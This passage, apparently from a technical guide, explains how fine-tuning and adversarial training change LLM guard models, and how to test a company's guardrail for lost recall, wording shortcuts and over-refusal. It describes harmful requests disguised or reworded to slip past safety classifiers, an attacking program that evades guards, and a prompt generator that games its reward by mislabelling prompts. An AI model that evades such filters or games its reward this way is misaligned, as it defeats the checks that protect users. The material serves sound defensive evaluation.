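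Ilin and colleagues traced the failure of reinforcement learning to the reward, which rose with the classifier's loss. Suppose the pipeline asks the generator for a safe prompt. If the generator writes a safe prompt that is hard to classify, the classifier might give it a 0.60 probability of being unsafe, and the loss is 0.92. If the generator instead writes a plainly harmful prompt, the classifier might correctly put that probability at 0.98, but the prompt is still labelled "safe", so the loss is 3.9. The reward for the mislabelled prompt is therefore about four times as high. The generator learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, and the classifier then trained on the wrong labels.

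DARWIN's attacking program could go wrong in the same way. If a disguise removes the harm from a harmful prompt, the guardrail is right to call the result "safe", but the program would count that verdict as a successful attack. The separate model in step 4 of its loop is there to remove such cases. This problem doesn't depend on the starting checkpoint, so a company that begins with a guard model needs the same check. Ilin and colleagues found the mislabelled prompts only by reading the generator's output, and reading a sample from every round, in addition to any automatic filtering, would take little extra work.

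## What further training can damage in a guard model

Further training can raise a guardrail's score on the new data while causing damage that testing on that data doesn't reveal. The guardrail may lose the boundary between harmful and harmless inputs that the guard model had learned, which lowers recall on old test prompts even after developers reset the decision threshold. It may also learn a shortcut by relying on a feature of the wording that happened to go with one label in the training data. Recall on the old prompts may then stay the same, with errors appearing only when someone words the same kind of request differently.

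### Fine-tuning on harmless instructions

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* tested whether training on harmless data alone can ruin a guard model. The team fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 3.0 on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They used LoRA with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and made three passes over the data, about 190 updates.

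To measure the boundary inside each model, the team ran 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts (some of them repeats) and recorded the last layer's vector for the final token. They then calculated a separation score, which compares the distance between the two groups with the spread inside them:

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}{\sigma_{\text{harmful}} + \sigma_{\text{harmless}}}$$

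Here $\mu$ is a group's average vector and $\sigma$ is the average distance of its members from $\mu$. Before training, Granite Guardian's two group averages were 12.19 apart and its score was 0.68, so the two $\sigma$ values added up to about 18.

The team tested behaviour with 20 harmful prompts and used a keyword search to classify each output as refusal, compliance or, if it was neither, "ambiguous". The table also includes a third version of each model, trained with a penalty that the team proposes as a remedy.

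| Guard model | Refusals: before | Refusals: after | Refusals: with penalty | Separation: before | Separation: after | Separation: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% | 5% | 20% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

All 20 of Granite Guardian's outputs were ambiguous after training. The team attributes this to guard models storing the distinction between harmful and harmless in a few internal directions, which ordinary training easily overwrites. But Granite Guardian's measured similarity to the original model and the distance between its averages are both exactly 0.00. All-zero vectors would produce these values, so a numerical fault could also explain them.

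Llama Guard 3's results show a problem with the behaviour test. The keyword search counted one of the original model's 20 outputs as a refusal and 18 as ambiguous, yet Bassani and Sanchez found that it missed only 1% of plainly unsafe prompts. A guard model writes "unsafe" where a chat assistant would decline, so counting refusals doesn't show whether it detected the harm.

Ambiguous outputs also make it hard to tell what further training has damaged. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) includes examples of fine-tuned Llama models whose answers were too incoherent to judge reliably for safety. Granite Guardian clearly stopped working as a filter, but it may have lost only its output format and not its ability to detect harm. Comparing the probability of "unsafe" on harmful and harmless prompts, in the guard model's own template, would help show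 whether it kept that ability.

WildGuard's separation score rose slightly even though its refusals fell. The distance between its average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 11.03 to 7.94, but the spread within each group shrank by about the same proportion. Its vectors may therefore still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, in which case the damage is in how the model turns those vectors into an answer.

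### The proposed penalty on internal change

The remedy in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* adds a term to the loss that keeps the model's internal vectors close to their original values in the directions that matter most for safety. Leaving out the averages over examples, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert w_\ell \odot U_\ell\,(h_\ell - h_\ell^{0}) \big\rVert^2$$

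For each monitored layer $\ell$, $h_\ell$ is the current model's vector for a safety prompt and $h_\ell^0$ is the original model's vector for the same prompt. The matrix $U_\ell$ keeps 32 directions, chosen mainly to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The weights $w_\ell$ give some of these directions more influence than others, and $\lambda$ grows when training on the new task conflicts with the penalty.

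With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts. The team also tested WildGuard on four public benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning but was 3.6% with the penalty. None of these behaviour tests included harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would also have done well. The penalty also requires more computation, because each update needs the original model's vectors as well as the new ones.

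The separation score may be an unreliable early warning during training, although the team recommends it for that purpose. In the team's own results, the score and the refusal rate moved in opposite directions for both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Chat models show a similar mismatch. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) measured how far training had turned the internal direction associated with refusal. A version of Mistral-7B whose direction was almost unchanged complied with 46.7% of harmful requests, compared with 1.0% for a version whose direction had turned much further.

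### Does the damage carry over to labelled safety data?

The answers in Alpaca are never safety verdicts, so the training loss doesn't depend on whether a guard model can still recognise harm. With labelled safety data, the loss would rise if the model stopped distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones. A model that gave every prompt a 0.5 probability of being unsafe would have a loss of 0.69, and training would push it to separate the two classes again.

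*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 harmless prompts. The learning rate was five times that of the Alpaca experiment, and training took 338 updates instead of about 190. Despite this heavier training, recall on a set of indirectly worded requests rose from 5% to 41% with the same limit on false positives. The two studies used different tests, but this result suggests that the labels matter more than the amount of training.

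Labelled data can still destroy the model's boundary between safe and unsafe content if the labels are one-sided. Suppose the home-repair company collects 2,000 false alarms from its logs and trains only on those. Every label is "safe", so a model that labels everything safe reaches a loss near zero. Even training on both labels may not preserve the model's ability to detect a harm category that is missing from the data.

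### The same requests in different words

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and had a language model rewrite each one at three levels of explicitness. In one example, the blunt version demands a foolproof plan to rob an old lady. The direct version asks how to take money from an elderly woman without her noticing, and the indirect version asks how a character in a story might take financial advantage of an elderly neighbour. Two language models, including the one that did the rewriting, checked that all three versions ask for the same thing. Human annotators confirmed this for nearly all of a sample of 100.

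Even before further training, the guard models relied on explicit wording. With thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt requests and 40% of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% and 15%. The guard models were weakest on the requests that the chat assistant in the experiment, Gemma-4-31B-IT, was also least likely to refuse. It answered 340 of the indirect requests and only 12 of the blunt ones.

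Karne then took the average difference between Qwen3Guard's internal vectors for blunt and indirect requests and added it to the vectors for indirect requests, without changing the text. This made Qwen3Guard flag 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, up from 26%.

To see whether training could remove this dependence, Karne used 450 of the requests for training and 197 for testing. He trained each version of Qwen3Guard with LoRA for one pass, with three random seeds, and reset its threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. The table gives averages over the seeds. Recall covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answers when the wording is indirect. External recall is the average over 24 harmful test sets, 21 of which are variants of SORRY-Bench.

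| Harmful training data | Harmless training data | Recall, indirect requests | False positives, ordinary wording | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, XSTest | External recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched) | None | 23.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44.2% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46.1% |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts and OR-Bench | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33.4% |
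| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts | 97.8% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64.0% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts in three wordings | 88.9% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55.3% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts in three wordings, and OR-Bench | 91.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 44.1% |
| Three wordings | 450 prompts with harm words, in three wordings | 40.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts and 450 with harm words, all in three wordings | 90.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 53.1% |
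| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts and 1,500 with harm words, all in three wordings | 87.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 6.7% | 50.6% |
| Three wordings | Ordinary prompts and 450 with harm words, all in three wordings, with an output penalty | 87.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |

In another table in the paper, the version with three wordings on both sides plus OR-Bench has slightly higher false positive rates, 1.3% on ordinary wording and 2.1% on indirect wording.

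### Why rewording only the harmful requests fails

Rewording only the harmful requests gave the highest recall, but the guardrail also flagged 16.1% of indirectly worded harmless prompts. Almost all the indirect text in its training data was labeled "unsafe", so indirect wording alone predicted the label well.

Each training run had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If $a$ is the share of harmful examples with indirect wording and $b$ is the share of harmless ones, then

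$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{indirect}) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The next table assumes that 2% of ordinary prompts and all OR-Bench prompts are indirect. About 2% of the original harmful requests were indirect.

| Training data | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of "unsafe" given indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wordings of harmful requests only | 33% | 2% | 94% |
| Three wordings on both sides | 33% | 33% | 50% |
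| Three wordings on both sides, and OR-Bench | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Original harmful requests, with ordinary prompts and OR-Bench | 2% | 51% | 4% |

When the examples for both labels include three wordings, indirect wording no longer helps predict the label, so the model has to rely on the content. False positives on indirect wording fell from 16.1% to 1.1%, and recall stayed at 88.9%.

Adding OR-Bench to the training data created the opposite shortcut, because its prompts sound close to harmful and are often indirect but are labeled "safe". A developer might add them to reduce over-refusal, but they lowered XSTest false positives by only about one point when the data already had three wordings on both the harmful and safe sides. External recall fell from 55.3% to 44.1%, no better than the untouched model. Recall on the persuasion variants, such as requests that cite an authority or expert,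 fell from 36.1% to 3.5%.

### Harm words and ordinary fine-tuning

Further training made Qwen3Guard flag more of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which contain words such as "kill" in harmless questions. The untouched model flagged one of them (0.4%). After training on the original harmful requests and ordinary prompts, it flagged an average of about 34 (13.7%), and after training on three wordings of each, about 24 (9.4%). The ordinary harmless prompts contained few such words, so the model learned to treat the words as evidence of harm.

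This could be a serious problem for the home-repair company, whose customers may ask harmless questions such as how to bleed a radiator or kill mould. A test on general WildChat traffic would miss most of the damage, since false positives there stayed below 1%.

Training on the original requests also lowered recall on the group with disguised and other adversarial prompts from 68.2% to 56.5%, even though average external recall rose by two points. A company that fine-tunes a guard model on a few hundred plainly worded requests could therefore catch more of its own cases but become easier to attack.

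Karne repeated five of these versions with Llama Guard 3, and the side effects were larger:

| Training of Llama Guard 3 | Recall, indirect requests | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, XSTest | External recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| Original requests, ordinary prompts | 40.6% | 0.1% | 37.3% | 36.3% |
| Three wordings of harmful requests only | 99.0% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 58.8% |
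| Three wordings on both sides | 90.5% | 1.3% | 29.6% | 44.0% |
| With added harm-word prompts and output penalty | 90.2% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 47.5% |

The gain from training looks smaller if harm-related words are common in the company's harmless traffic. With a threshold that flags 5% of WildChat prompts, Qwen3Guard without further training flags 8.0% of XSTest and has an external recall of 62%. Training it with three wordings on both sides lowers external recall to 55% at a similar XSTest rate, but raises recall on the indirect requests from 62% to 89%.

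The high recall on indirect requests may also depend on the rewriting model's style, since the same model wrote the indirect versions for both training and testing. The gains were smaller on the external sets, which are a better measure of performance on other styles.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in agents trained to reject attacks. These agents missed 73% to 86% of attacks that avoided the familiar cues and wrongly rejected 25% to 71% of harmless content.

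### Finding the cause

A company can check for both kinds of damage by running the old and new checkpoints, each with its own threshold, on the same prompts. The test should include both harmful and harmless prompts in every style in the training data.

| Symptom after training | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or incoherent text in place of verdicts | The new data taught a different task or output format | Read the raw outputs, then compare the verdict-token probabilities in the original template |
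| Lower recall on old prompts at the same false positive rate | A weaker boundary, or harm categories missing from the new data | Break recall down by category and disguise |
| Lower F1 but unchanged AUPRC | The scores have shifted | Reset the threshold before changing the training |
| More false positives on indirect harmless prompts | Indirect wording appeared mostly with the label "unsafe" | Reword harmless prompts in the same way as the harmful ones |
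| More false positives on XSTest but not on ordinary traffic | Harm words appeared mostly with the label "unsafe" | Test harmless questions from the company's field that contain such words |
| Lower recall on persuasion or role-play after adding harmless examples | The style of those examples became evidence of safety | Test harmful requests written in that style |
| A threshold very close to 1 | The harmless training data doesn't resemble ordinary traffic | Plot the scores of ordinary harmless messages |

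The last symptom appeared when the only harmless prompts Karne used were ones containing harm words. The model then gave 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts scores near 1. Keeping false positives at 1% required a threshold of 0.9995, and external recall fell to 18%. In an earlier set of runs, the harmless prompts came from OpenAssistant, another public collection, and every threshold rose above 0.99.

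### Matched harmless examples

The most direct way to fix a shortcut is to give both labels the same mix of styles. If the company rewrites 450 burglary requests as stories and indirect questions, it should rewrite ordinary repair questions in the same ways. DARWIN-Guard applies the same principle to attacks with its disguised harmless prompts. Rewritten prompts need the same check that their labels are still correct.

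Matching reduces the false positives but also lowers recall. In Karne's Qwen3Guard runs, rewording the harmless examples lowered external recall from 64.0% to 55.3%. Adding 450 prompts with harm words reduced XSTest false positives from 9.4% to 6.8%, but using 1,500 brought almost no further improvement.

### Replay of earlier data

Replay means mixing earlier data into a new training set. The best evidence on its side effects comes from chat models, where refusing a request is roughly equivalent to flagging it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two chat models on coding, German summaries and science questions, one task after another. They added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples: 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that looked harmful.

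The study compared two ways of using the safety examples. Supervised replay trains the model on a stored good answer, while output matching trains it to reproduce the original model's scores for each possible next token. The figures are averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama 3: harmful requests answered | Llama 3: harmless requests refused |
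|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The harmless requests here are difficult ones from OR-Bench, so the refusal rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. The comparison still shows that replay can overcorrect. With both methods combined, a buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples lowered Mistral's needless refusals by 11 to 15 points in two of the task orders, but raised harmful compliance by 1 to 6 points.

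Adding more safety data doesn't always help. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) mixed 500 to 4,000 general safety examples into fine-tuning data, and the unwanted behaviour stayed common even with four times as many safety examples as task examples. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), mixing in safety data recovered less than half of the 47.8 points that a Llama chat model had lost through training on successive domains. A smaller set of carefully chosen examples can work better. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) selected examples by type of response and variety of harm, and reduced harmful outputs by up to 41% with 0.05% extra training data.

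The company should choose replay examples from the categories and disguises it wants the guard model to keep detecting, and include harmless examples written in the same styles.

### A penalty for leaving the original outputs

Output matching keeps the original model's faults along with its strengths. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama 3 still refused about three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Karne limited this problem by applying the penalty only to harmless examples, so that the scores of harmful requests were free to rise:

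$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + w\,s\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy for one example, $s$ is 1 if the example is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, and $w$ was set to 1. The last factor measures how far the verdict probabilities have moved from the original model's. Since the original model's outputs don't change, the company can compute them once and store them.

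With the same training examples, the penalty lowered Qwen3Guard's XSTest false positives from 6.8% to 4.8%, while recall on indirect requests fell from 90.2% to 87.6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Changing $w$ from 0.3 to 10 had little effect.

Like training towards the original scores, the penalty can hinder a change of policy. For example, Llama Guard scored the shed lock question at 0.90, but the company now labels it "safe". If training minimised the loss on that message alone with $w = 1$, its score would fall only to about 0.52, and a threshold of 0.5 would still block it. The company should therefore leave out the penalty for examples whose label has changed.

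### Stopping early or leaving the weights alone

The company can also save checkpoints during training and test each one on the old task, resetting the threshold each time. It then keeps the checkpoint that does best on the new policy without falling below a set minimum on the old task. With 200 harmful prompts and a recall of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a drop of that size may be due to chance.

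Damage doesn't always grow steadily. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's task orders without replay, the share of harmful requests that Mistral answered rose from 52.1% to 65.4% and then 72.9%, but fell to 57.9% after the third task. Those measurements come from successive tasks, not steps within one run, but they are a reason to compare all the saved checkpoints before choosing one. Neither the Alpaca experiment nor Karne's tested early stopping on guard models. A model stopped early learns less of the new policy, and early stopping can't catch a shortcut unless the old test includes the relevant wording.

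Some changes don't require further training. *LiSA* (2026) leaves the guard model frozen and turns users' corrections into a memory of policy rules that the system consults when judging later messages. The model's original boundary stays intact, but the corrections can be sparse or wrong, and harmful messages that nobody reports add nothing to the memory.

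## How to test whether the starting checkpoint made the difference

Suppose the home-repair company adversarially trains Qwen3Guard and gets a good guardrail. The company has to test for itself whether the general model Qwen3-8B would have done just as well, because no published experiment appears to have compared the two.

### Four versions of the guardrail

The experiment pairs each of two starting checkpoints with each of two kinds of training. The four resulting versions of the guardrail, called arms, differ only in these two factors.

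| Starting checkpoint | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | General, ordinary | General, adversarial |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard, ordinary | Guard, adversarial |

The checkpoints being compared must be the same size and come from the same family. In the companion experiment by Liao and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 beat the general Qwen model but Qwen3Guard lost to it, so a comparison across families could have supported either conclusion.

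All four arms should train on the same requests and labels. In the adversarial arms, half of the examples are disguised copies of the other half. The ordinary arms can use each original twice, so every arm makes the same number of updates.

Experimenters can easily change the number of updates by accident. When Karne added OR-Bench prompts to Qwen3Guard's training data, the dataset doubled and training went from 338 updates to 675. The longer training could have contributed to the drop in external recall that followed, but probably only a little, because another version with as many training rows but no OR-Bench prompts kept most of its external recall.

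The company can give each arm equal tuning effort by trying the same three learning rates and choosing the best one for that arm on the same validation prompts. Each arm needs its own choice because a learning rate that suits the guard model may be too low for the general model. The choice must not depend on results from the held-out attack families. Reading the score from the verdict-token probabilities, as Karne did, also keeps the general model from losing points for badly formatted output.

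Each arm needs its own threshold, set to the same false positive rate on the same harmless messages. The choice of messages can change which detector performs better. Karne counted how many of 344 harmful requests got past each detector at a false positive rate of 1%. With thresholds set on WildChat, Qwen3Guard missed 245 and Latent Guard, a detector that reads the chat assistant's internal activations, missed 261. With thresholds set on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, Qwen3Guard missed 330 and Latent Guard missed 283. The company should therefore set the thresholds on harmless messages from its own traffic.

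Finally, every arm needs several runs with different random seeds. Five seeds per arm would mean 20 runs. Liao and colleagues needed 30 minutes for one LoRA run on eight GPUs, so 20 runs would take ten hours at that rate. The adversarial arms will take longer because the attacking program has to query the guardrail many times.

### Shared attacks and adapted attacks

Attacks developed against one arm can't fairly compare it with the others. Suppose an attacking program disguises 200 harmful requests and gets 120 of them past the guard arm. The guard arm's recall on those 120 prompts is zero by construction. If the general arm catches 30 of them, that doesn't show it is the stronger filter, because the program didn't search for disguises that get past the general arm.

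The company needs two tests. The first uses a shared set of disguised prompts, written without feedback from any arm. Qi and colleagues used such a set to test on held-out attack families. A shared set allows a direct comparison of the arms, but a real attacker would adapt to the guardrail.

In the second test, the attacking program starts over against each arm, with the same source requests and the same maximum number of attempts. Qi and colleagues' program stores the disguises that worked on earlier requests, so they cleared its memory whenever the target changed and kept the requests in the same order. Otherwise, the program could have attacked later arms with disguises it had stored from earlier ones.

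The success rate may not distinguish the arms if the attacker has many attempts. With up to 60 attempts, DARWIN's program got more than 99% of HarmBench requests past both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. The two guards differed in the average number of attempts, which was 2.7 for Qwen3Guard and 3.7 for YuFeng-XGuard. The company should report the success rate after 1, 5, 20 and 60 attempts.

Another check is to replay the attacks found against each arm on the other three. If attacks found against the guard arm mostly fail against the general arm, and vice versa, the two arms have different weaknesses even if their recall is the same. Qi and colleagues made a similar comparison across seven stages of training, running every saved attacker against every saved guardrail.

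### Starting weights or extra data

The main confound is that the guard model has already been trained on more safety data, as Llama Guard had been in Meta's ToxicChat experiment. If the model trained from the guard checkpoint performs better, the guard's weights may be a better starting point, or the model may have learned from more examples in total.

A company that only wants the better filter can ignore this distinction. But if the extra examples explain the lead, the company could add them to a general model's training and still be free to choose another licence, size or output format.

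A fifth arm can test this by training the general model on the guard model's published training data along with the company's own. Alibaba has not released Qwen3Guard's training data, but WildGuard's 86,759 training items are public. A company that wants the fifth arm should therefore run the whole experiment with WildGuard and the model it was built from, Mistral-7B-v0.3.

The fifth arm should receive the same adversarial training as the others, with WildGuard's items mixed in. If training lasts 320 updates with 32 new examples in each, each update must also include about 271 of WildGuard's items to cover them all once. The company should average the loss separately over the new examples and WildGuard's items, then add the two averages. Otherwise WildGuard's items would get almost 90% of the weight in the loss.

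If the fifth arm matches the adversarially trained guard arm, the extra data accounts for the guard model's lead. If it only matches the general arm, the published examples alone are not enough to produce that lead. The order of training may matter, or WildGuard's developers may have trained on those examples more effectively. Training Mistral first on WildGuard's data and then on the company's data would be less informative, because the first stage would nearly recreate WildGuard.

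The guard model may also have an advantage on the test because its earlier training data included a family of disguises that the company kept out of its own data. Karne removed test prompts that closely matched anything he had used for fine-tuning, which reduced one set of disguised prompts from 2,000 to 1,687, but he could not do the same for Qwen3Guard's original training data. The company can also search WildGuard's original data for matches, but for Qwen3Guard the best available precaution is to write new disguises that rely on tricks invented after its release.

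### A worked example

All results in this example are invented. The company tests the four arms on 500 harmful prompts from held-out attack families, with every threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate.

| Starting checkpoint | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 62% | 83% |
| Guard model | 74% | 86% |
| Guard model's lead | 12 points | 3 points |

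Adversarial training added 21 points to the general model and 12 to the guard model. The general model with adversarial training scored nine points higher than the guard model without it, so in this example the kind of training mattered more than the starting checkpoint.

To judge the remaining lead of three points, the company should compare the two adversarial arms prompt by prompt:

| | General arm catches | General arm misses |
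|---|---|---|
| Guard arm catches | 390 | 40 |
| Guard arm misses | 25 | 45 |

The 435 prompts on which both arms gave the same verdict say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 65. If $b$ is the number caught only by the guard arm and $c$ the number caught only by the general arm, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-25)^2}{40+25} = \frac{225}{65} \approx 3.46$$

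The 40 to 25 split among the 65 disagreements gives a p-value of about 0.06. If the arms were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the p-value approximates the chance of a split at least this uneven. A test that ignored the pairing and treated 83% and 86% as results from separate sets of prompts would give a p-value of about 0.19.

Statistical software offers several versions of the test. A common one subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives a p-value of 0.08 here. The exact test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly, which gives 0.082. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that both versions are too likely to miss real differences. They recommend the mid-p version instead, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Here that gives 0.082 − 0.018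 = 0.064.

The result is weak evidence that this guard arm catches more attacks than this general arm. The 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from just below zero to about six points, so the company can't conclude that the two are equal either. If the true lead is three points and the arms disagree on 13% of prompts, the company would need about 1,100 prompts for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

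McNemar's test also doesn't check whether the guard model's lead really shrank from 12 points to 3. To check this, the company can draw 500 prompts at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and calculate the recall of all four arms on them. Repeating this several thousand times gives a confidence interval for the nine-point change. The lead shrinks partly because adversarial training leaves fewer misses to prevent. The guard model had 32% fewer misses than the general model with ordinary training and 18% fewer with adversarial training, so its advantage also shrinks on this measure, but less sharply.

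All these calculations treat the 500 prompts as independent. If the prompts are 100 requests, each disguised in five ways, a model that detects one version of a request will often detect the others, and the true uncertainty is larger than calculated. In that case, the company should resample whole requests, keeping all five versions together, as Karne did with his three wordings. It should also list the results by attack family, because the whole 15-prompt lead could come from a single family.

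### Adding variation between runs

The test so far compares two finished filters. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes this from comparing two training methods. A manufacturer of blood-cell analysers only needs to know which finished classifier is more accurate, because it will sell that one. The maker of an email program that keeps learning to recognise junk mail needs to know which training method usually works better. The home-repair company needs to compare finished filters when it chooses one to deploy, and training methods when it decides which checkpoint to use for future retraining.

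Dietterich lists four sources of random variation: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the training method, and wrong labels in the test set. McNemar's test on a single pair of runs does not measure variation from the training examples or from randomness in training. In fine-tuning, the random seed can affect the order of the examples and the initial LoRA matrices. In adversarial training, it can also affect which disguises the attacking program tries, so a small early difference can lead to different training data later.

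Suppose five seeds give the guard arm leads of 3, 6, −1, 4 and 1 points, again invented. The average is 2.6 points and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the 95% confidence interval is

$$2.6 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{2.7}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 2.6 \pm 3.4$$

or about −0.8 to 6.0 points. Adding prompts to the test would not remove the variation between seeds. To include both kinds of uncertainty, the company can resample seeds and prompts together. Karne averaged three seeds but resampled only the requests, so his published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow for predicting what a new training run would do.

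Repeating a run with a new seed leaves the training examples unchanged. For methods that are practical to run ten times, Dietterich recommends a test that splits the data in half five times and trains on each half. That test suits this comparison poorly because the guard model's advantage seems to depend on the number of labels, so halving the data could change the result. A company with 5,000 labelled messages could instead divide them into five sets of 1,000 and train every arm on each set. This would measure how the choice of examples affects that advantage, but only for training sets of 1,000.

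### Acceptance checklist

A higher score on disguised prompts isn't enough reason to accept a new guardrail. The company should write down its pass marks before training and apply them to every seed, because picking the best seed afterwards exaggerates the result.

New datasets should come from at least two sources, because the measured gain can vary widely between them. On one collection of real companion conversations, Liao and colleagues' guardrail improved the average F1 across categories by 18 points over Llama Guard 3 with the same policy, but on another the gain was less than two points.

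Over-refusal needs testing at the threshold the company will use. One of Karne's versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 9.4% of XSTest's safe prompts when its threshold allowed 1% false positives on WildChat, but 32.7% when it allowed 5%. At the 1% setting, four guard models without further training flagged between 0% and 4% of these prompts, so 4% is a reasonable upper limit for a new guardrail.

The pass marks below are examples for the home-repair company.

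| Check | How to test it | Example pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| New harms | Keep one harm category, such as tampering with electricity meters, out of the new training data and describe it only in the policy text | Recall at least as high as the untouched guard model's with the same policy text |
| New datasets | Relabel prompts from two or more outside sources under the company's policy | Better recall on each dataset, not only on average |
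| Held-out attack families | Run the shared attack set and new attacks adapted to each arm, and report each family separately | Higher recall than the ordinary arm overall, and no family more than 10 points lower |
| Over-refusal | Test XSTest, harmless repair questions with words such as "kill" or "bleed", and disguised harmless prompts | No more than 4% flagged on XSTest, with limits for the other two based on the company's traffic |
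| The original guard model's task | Test old prompts in categories whose policy has not changed, and replies too if the filter will check them | 95% confidence interval for the change in recall stays above −3 points |
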